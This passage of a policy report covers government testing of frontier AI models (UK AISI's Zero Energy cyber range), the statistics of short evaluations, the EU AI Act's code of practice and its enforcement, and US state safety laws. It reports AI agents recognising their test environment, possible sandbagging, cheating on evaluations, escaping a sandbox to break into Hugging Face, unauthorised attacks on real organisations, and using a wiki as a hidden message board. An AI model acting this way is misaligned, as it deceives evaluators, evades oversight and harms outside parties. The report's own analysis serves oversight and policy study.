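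The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the outcome on 1 December, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
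| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The two successful models formed theories about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A real company might have been harder to attack. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape notice. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, so although they had no passwords, they in effect began with a foothold inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute plans to test break-ins from outside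 and attacks from an existing foothold separately in the next version of the test.

However, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than they showed, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened network is convincing, but it does not show how often the public version, with its safeguards on, would help a criminal break into a real company.

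UK AISI had access to the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. On 17 November, OpenAI published a safety report that gave the model the company's highest rating for cyber danger, "Critical". OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky cybersecurity requests and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The public learned of UK AISI's results two weeks later.

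### The statistics of a short review

How far a series of failures can rule out a dangerous ability depends on the number of runs.

Suppose a model has the same chance of success, *p*, each time it attempts an attack, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures at 95 percent confidence, testers set this chance equal to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

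*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten runs, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so *p* is about 0.26. A model that would succeed in roughly one attempt out of four could therefore fail all ten runs through bad luck alone. More runs lower the limit, but slowly:

| Runs, all failures | Highest true success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even a success rate of 6 percent matters if attackers can keep trying, because 20 independent attempts would give them about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In the o1 test, the model failed 22 of the 40 American challenges on all ten attempts. Its true success rate on any one of those 22 could still have been as high as 26 percent.

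By the same reasoning, if a model succeeds in all 12 of 12 runs, its true success rate is at least 78 percent at the same level of confidence. Testers can therefore confirm a danger in a few days, but they can seldom rule one out in that time.

Money is not the main obstacle to running more tests. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 299 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, though failed runs might cost more if they ran until they reached a limit. Testers can run many copies at once, but they need time to fix faulty tests and read what the model did. UK AISI has released a tool that saves effort by adding runs where a result is uncertain and stopping once it is clear.

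The calculation also applies only to the setup tested. UK AISI found that models solved harder tasks when it raised the limits on how much computation they could use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, and the institute noted that more time or different prompting might have changed the result.

### Weak points, and the case for cooperation

The most obvious weakness of these reviews is the shortage of time. The institutes acknowledged in the o1 report that a longer test with more resources would have allowed clearer conclusions. Nearly two years later, UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. It could do useful work in that time because the Zero Energy test was ready. If a new model has an unexpected ability, there may be no suitable test for it.

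Building tests also takes skilled staff a long time. The British government describes the institute's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body, but two models solved its hardest range the first time it was used. Henry de Zoete, the chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Once every strong model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous.

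Some models can also identify the environment they are being tested in. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it normally would. This is a particular problem for loss-of-control tests, where good behaviour is the reassuring result. It does not cast doubt on the Zero Energy result, because a model cannot fake a successful break-in.

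In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. A score can therefore be too high as well as too low, unless testers check how the model got it.

Testing can cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at UK AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests, and later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack. A compulsory scheme would carry the same risk, and might lead to such incidents more often if it required more tests.

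The most serious limit is that neither institute's announced agreements give it the legal power to delay a release. If testers find something alarming on the last day, they can only warn the developer and other parts of the government. Companies can also decline testing altogether. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because the institutes can test them without the developer's agreement, though only once the weights are available to everyone. In July 2026, the two institutes jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

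Defenders of the agreements argue that cooperation gives the government help and information that it would lose under a hostile procedure. Developers know their models best and can help testers get the most out of them. They also supply versions without safeguards and discuss weaknesses that they might hide from a regulator who could fine them. Fall, CAISI's director, said the May 2026 agreements would help the centre expand its work "at a critical moment". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, adds that the institute benefits Britain diplomatically by keeping it in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful systems.

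There is good evidence that cooperation works with companies that want to take part. CAISI has tested models that remain unreleased, and UK AISI could run its hardest range on GPT-6.2 Astra before its public release. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to require its engineers to be helpful and frank.

But companies can cooperate with a government that also has legal power over them. Drug companies share a great deal of information with the FDA, partly because they cannot sell a medicine without its approval. AI companies answered the Commerce Department's compulsory survey in 2024 while their voluntary work with the institutes was getting under way. A government could continue to rely on agreements for most testing and keep a legal power for developers that refuse access or ignore a serious finding. Some companies might become more guarded if testers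 could use what they found against them. That risk seems worth accepting for the most dangerous models, because the current agreements offer no remedy when a developer refuses.

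## The European Union's code of practice and its enforcement, 2023 to 2026

The European Union (EU) set legal duties for the most capable models in its AI Act, whereas Britain and the United States have relied on companies to agree to tests. The EU asked independent experts to write a code of practice on how to meet these duties. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until a year later. Companies with models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to make them comply.

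### What the Act requires

The EU AI Act's closest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", one so capable that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can amend that threshold as technology changes. The threshold is a tenth of the one the United States used for compulsory reporting in 2024.

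Developers can estimate the computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data) and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same data, would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

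The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Recital 112 notes that developers can know this before training ends. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and the developer must then wait six months and present new evidence before asking for a reassessment.

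Article 55 sets the main safety duties. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack.

Under the code of practice, companies meet these duties mainly through two documents. Some American states have since begun to require similar ones. The first is a company-wide safety framework, which describes the risks the company examines, the level of risk it would accept and what it would do as a model approached that level. The second is a report on each model, which gives the evaluation results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The company should send this report to the Commission's AI Office by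 the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

This is a system of documentation and supervision, not licensing. No official has to read or approve the report before the model is released. The company sets its own limits for acceptable risk and decides whether its model is within them. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but usually only after people have started using the model.

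### The fight over foundation models in 2023

The Commission's first proposal for the Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use, such as sorting job applications, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies wanted to keep this approach. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, according to documents obtained by *Time* magazine. But after ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on all "foundation models", the term then used for general-purpose models. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts and register each model in an EU database. Later that month, more than 150 executives, including leaders of Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness.

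The Parliament then had to agree a final text with the EU's national governments. Spain, which chaired the governments' side, proposed stricter duties for the most powerful models and lighter ones for the rest. In November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves, and the talks stalled. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

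France and Germany each had a young developer that they hoped would compete with American companies. Mistral AI, in Paris, argued for regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and early shareholders. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, lobbied the German government along similar lines. The two companies gave the governments a reason to fear that the rules would entrench larger American rivals, which could better afford to comply.

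The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept the binding duties and fines that the Parliament wanted, rather than the self-regulation that the three governments had proposed. Only models with systemic risk would have to meet the strict safety duties. Other general-purpose models would mainly need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Commission thought the threshold of 10^25 operations would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, but no European model.

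The compromise also left much of the detail, including who should test the models, to a future code. The binding text left out the Parliament's requirement to involve independent experts, and a recital allowed either internal or external testing. Companies and campaigners therefore argued over external testing again when the code was written.

President Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal within days, warning that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced. But all the member states endorsed it in February 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

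### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

In September 2024 the AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting. They led four working groups:

- Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright.
- Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks.
- Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, chaired the group on technical safeguards.
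- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance.

The other eight experts served as vice-chairs. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening meeting on 30 September, including developers, other businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaigners. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote each draft, and participants could comment on it.

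The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. They were due to finish by 2 May but delivered the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect. The American government had meanwhile urged the Commission to abandon the code.

The experts also met model developers in separate workshops during each round. The Commission had announced these workshops at the start, on the grounds that the developers would have to follow the code.

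### Three provisions from draft to draft

Outside testing was among the most disputed provisions. The first draft required companies to arrange enough independent expert testing before releasing a model. The second draft kept outside testing, and in February 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, criticised it along with the copyright rules. The chairs then made the requirement firmer in the third draft. A company had to obtain an independent assessment of systemic risk before putting its model on the market, unless it could find no qualified assessor or could show that the model was sufficiently safe.

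The final text kept these exceptions and narrowed the outside evaluators' task. They now evaluate the model but do not have to assess whether the company was right to accept the overall risk. A company that searches and finds no qualified evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception, for models at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, may apply more often in practice, because a developer that releases frequent small upgrades could rely on it repeatedly.

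The list of systemic risks became shorter. The first draft had six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft still included discrimination, but the third had only four compulsory risks: cyberattacks, the same types of weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies could choose whether to consider discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. Several politicians who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, that making these optional was dangerous and undemocratic.

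The final text partly addressed their objection. Every signatory must fully assess the same four risks and also consider whether its model poses other systemic risks, including to public health and fundamental rights. This is stronger than the third draft but weaker than the first, because the company decides whether a risk to fundamental rights is serious enough to need a full assessment. The Commission still listed threats to fundamental rights as a systemic risk in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

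Successive drafts reduced what companies had to publish. The first draft required them to publish their safety frameworks and model reports with sensitive passages removed. By the third draft, they had to publish such information only where this was necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The final text kept that condition and allowed a summary in place of the full documents. The AI Office can see the unredacted versions, but outside researchers may be unable to check how a company reached its conclusions.

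### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving large technology companies privileged access. Developers such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had their own workshops, where they could talk directly with the chairs. Most other participants attended large online meetings, where they submitted written questions and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. The groups argued that this helped the companies weaken the code.

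The Commission justified its approach by saying that developers were the code's main users and knew how their models worked. It had promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. The chairs presented the drafts as their own independent work, based on the workshops and on written comments from every side.

Access was certainly unequal, but its effect on the text is harder to show. Developers complained about compulsory outside testing, but the chairs strengthened it in the next draft. The shorter list of risks and the limits on publication were closer to what companies wanted, though some safety experts also preferred a short list so that companies would concentrate on the gravest dangers. The Act itself also favoured developers by giving civil society only a supporting role.

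### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright provisions an overreach. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU AI Act. The second objection has some merit on outside testing, which the Act leaves optional. Meta must still comply with the Act, and under Article 55(2) it has to design its own way of doing so and persuade the Commission that this is adequate.

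### The simplification package

In July 2025, before the final code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the underlying law's rules on general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI. The Commission refused to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and they took effect on time.

The companies had more success with the other part of their request. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the EU's digital laws, a package often called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI became law in 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, until 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

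The package kept the safety duties for general-purpose models and did not delay their enforcement. It also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The office now supervises AI products made by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can therefore examine both a model and the developer's own chatbot, instead of leaving the chatbot to national regulators.

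### Powers since August 2026

During the first year, the Commission could ask developers for information but had little means of forcing them to answer. It planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out by article:

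| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or have outside experts do so, and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a developer to comply or reduce risks; restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

The percentage sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, and the fixed sum sets it for smaller ones. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. For one with a turnover of 100 million, 3 percent would be 3 million, so the maximum is 15 million.

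The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. Before ordering a developer to act under Article 93, it will normally hold talks in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding.

These powers make the European scheme much stronger than the voluntary British and American agreements. But their effect depends on whether the Commission uses them, and it must build its case against a model that may already have users. Withdrawing an open-weight model would also do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

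### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained its powers just after two serious incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

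The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request.

Virkkunen told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the office had sent these requests to more than 30 companies about copyright, but to only some leading developers about safety. It asked those developers how they kept people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. It did not send requests to every developer, because it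 was already in close contact with some.

In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission said that the company had submitted an incident report but would not say when. The code requires a first report within two days of a company learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten for a death. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before they confirmed it publicly. Without the date of the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was late. Whether misuse of a wiki counts as a serious incident is also debatable.

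On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had earlier offered the agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, so European officials too had gained some of their access through cooperation.

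The AI Office then questioned the two companies formally. It had judged the documents they provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In November the Commission asked for more information. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Officials also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

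On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company had been fined or ordered to restrict a model.

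Any case over the summer's incidents will face a legal difficulty because both happened during tests, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Commission could act on them. The Commission can answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess risks arising from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

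The Commission's argument seems stronger for a model already on the EU market at the time of the incident, because the exemption covers only work done before a model is placed on the market. For an unreleased model, a court would have to reconcile the exemption with the duty to assess risks from development. If the court put the exemption first, the Act would offer little protection against a model that escapes during testing, however dangerous the model was.

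The AI Office also has few people for this work. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office can consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on loss of control in October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

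Enforcement also provokes political opposition. After the Commission announced an 890 million euro fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, argued in July that the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years, and that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

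In November several civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify figures such as computing use and evaluation results. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The Commission already has the legal power to do much of this, since Article 92 lets it demand access to a model and test the developer's claims directly.

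## State laws from California's vetoed bill to independent audits, 2024 to 2026

The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market. No American state has given its officials that power over frontier models. In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have banned the release of dangerous frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but let the companies decide whether to release a model.

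### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, describes what developers would have had to do:

- **Before training,** they would have had to secure the model against intruders, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely.
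- **Before release,** they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", keep the results and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. Critical harm meant disasters such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
- **If an unreasonable risk remained,** they could not have released the model.
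- **Every year,** they would have had to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance.

The bill would have let developers judge the risk of their own models instead of requiring a licence, and the state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set audit standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

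### The August 2024 amendments and the campaign

Anthropic wrote to Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill if he changed it. It objected most to a new state agency and to penalties for companies whose models had not yet harmed anyone. On 15 August the Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill with amendments that met many of these requests:

- The attorney general could seek fines only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.
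- The committee dropped the proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, and kept the smaller board.
- Developers no longer risked prosecution for perjury over their safety statements.
- They had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause it.
- People who spent less than $10 million on adapting someone else's open-weight model would not become responsible for it.

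The last change addressed complaints from start-ups and open-source developers. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

Other developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, still opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the security risks and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Eight of California's members of Congress urged Newsom to veto it, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Supporters included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies.

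Opponents reasonably worried that a duty to prevent harm would discourage developers from publishing open-weight models, which they cannot recall. The shutdown duty was less of a threat than many critics suggested, because the final bill applied it only to copies the developer controlled.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating AI, and agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

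Newsom's objection about size looks weaker in hindsight, because a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models. It still has some force against expensive duties, since a law that misses dangerous small models and burdens safe large ones does more damage when compliance costs more. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development.

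### The expert working group

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders to study the regulation of frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency the next day, 19 March. The group did not have to answer the comments because it was only advising the governor. It published the final text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June. In it, the group noted that AI capabilities had improved rapidly since the veto, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, a news article from that week.

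The group adopted the principle of "trust but verify". It said companies should design their own safety practices, because they know most about their models, but should disclose the evidence and let outsiders check it. It drew a comparison with the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. It also warned against relying on a single threshold and wanted officials to be able to change both what is measured and where the cutoff is set.

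### From the group's advice to SB 53

Wiener already had a modest bill before the legislature, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July 2025 he expanded it to carry out the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A committee then added more of the recommendations. The table traces the recommendations through the July bill to the text that became law. Its source for the July bill is the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

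| The group's advice | Bill in July 2025, with committee amendments | Law signed in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose risks and safeguards | Publish a safety protocol and a report on each model | Kept, but simpler, with a short report for smaller developers |
| Require incident reports from developers and accept them from others | Developers report within 15 days; the public may report too | Same deadline, but fewer incidents count |
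| Use independent assessors | Annual audits from 2030 | No audits; companies say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Only employees who work on the most serious safety risks |
| Keep thresholds up to date | Attorney general can change which developers are covered | A state department advises and the legislature decides |
| Oversee models used inside the company | Publish the company's risk assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |

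The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue above which a company had to meet the fullest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. The final law was stricter in one respect. The July bill defined a catastrophe as killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people or causing over $1 billion of damage, and the final law lowered the number of people to 50.

Lobbying's influence is easier to trace here than in China or Brussels. The committee said the bill's authors had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another technology association opposed it unless Wiener amended it. Anthropic, unions and safety groups supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also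 attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late change that left many workers unprotected.

The last major amendments are dated 5 September, six days before the committee's final hearing. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September and presented it as a model for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

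The law requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework much like the one in the EU's code. The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the day of release. The state sets no standard that the model must meet and has no right to test it. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years.

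### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, originally included mandatory outside audits, but lawmakers removed them before the vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They kept a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so the bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

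Technology companies lobbied New York Governor Kathy Hochul, who then asked for a weaker version of the RAISE Act. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that in December 2025 she agreed to sign the original bill if lawmakers made her requested changes the next year. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

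| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the developer finds an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Reporting time | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incidents to report | Some that show a greater risk, even if nobody was harmed | Mostly incidents that caused harm |
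| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office that can make rules |

MultiState had described even the June version as mainly a transparency bill. Its ban depended on the developer's judgement, so it would have been hard to enforce against a company that convinced itself its model was safe. But it would have prevented a company from releasing a model it had found unreasonably dangerous. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the original fines, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the reduction in fines and the switch to revenue.

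The governor's version also usefully added an office in the Department of Financial Services that can require further reporting and publication, so New York could correct a weak reporting rule without passing another law. Large developers must file a statement with the state every two years and pay fees to fund the office, which gives it a source of money apart from general taxes. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

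### Illinois and independent audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It is largely modelled on the California and New York laws but adds a requirement for outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue over $500 million must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins notes that neither of the other states requires this. Companies must publish their safety frameworks from 1 January 2028 too. Other duties start a year earlier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

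The audit should make it harder for a company to promise tests and then skip them. But it takes place once a year rather than before each release, so a company could launch a model a month after one audit and sell it for eleven months before the next. Each developer also writes its own framework, so a company that promises little will find the audit easier to pass.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may be reluctant to lose a client. California started to address this problem in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes both laws.

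### The three laws by the seven questions

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | More than 10^26 operations; fullest duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same | Much the same |
| What access? | None for the state | None for the state | None for the state; an auditor checks compliance |
| For how long? | No review period before release | No review period | No review period; the audit is annual |
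| What do they test? | The company chooses its own tests | The company chooses | The company chooses |
| Who decides on release? | The company | The company | The company |
| What follows a bad result? | The company follows its own framework; fines up to $1 million per violation | Same approach; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Same approach; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| What becomes public? | Frameworks and model reports, with some passages removed; incident reports stay confidential | Safety frameworks and model reports | Safety practices; the state may not freely share reports on internal use |

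A bad test result can still delay a release if the company's framework says it will. The state then enforces the company's promise rather than a limit the legislature chose. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the emphasis on disclosure because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to avoid writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one for leaving officials without any power over a model that fails its developer's own tests.

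### Who enforces the laws

In California, companies send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue them for fines. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". By February 2026 his office was building a dedicated AI oversight programme, though the programme also covers chatbots that harm children (The Standard, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*).

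The fines are small for such large companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue, whereas the EU can fine it 3 percent or more. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents.

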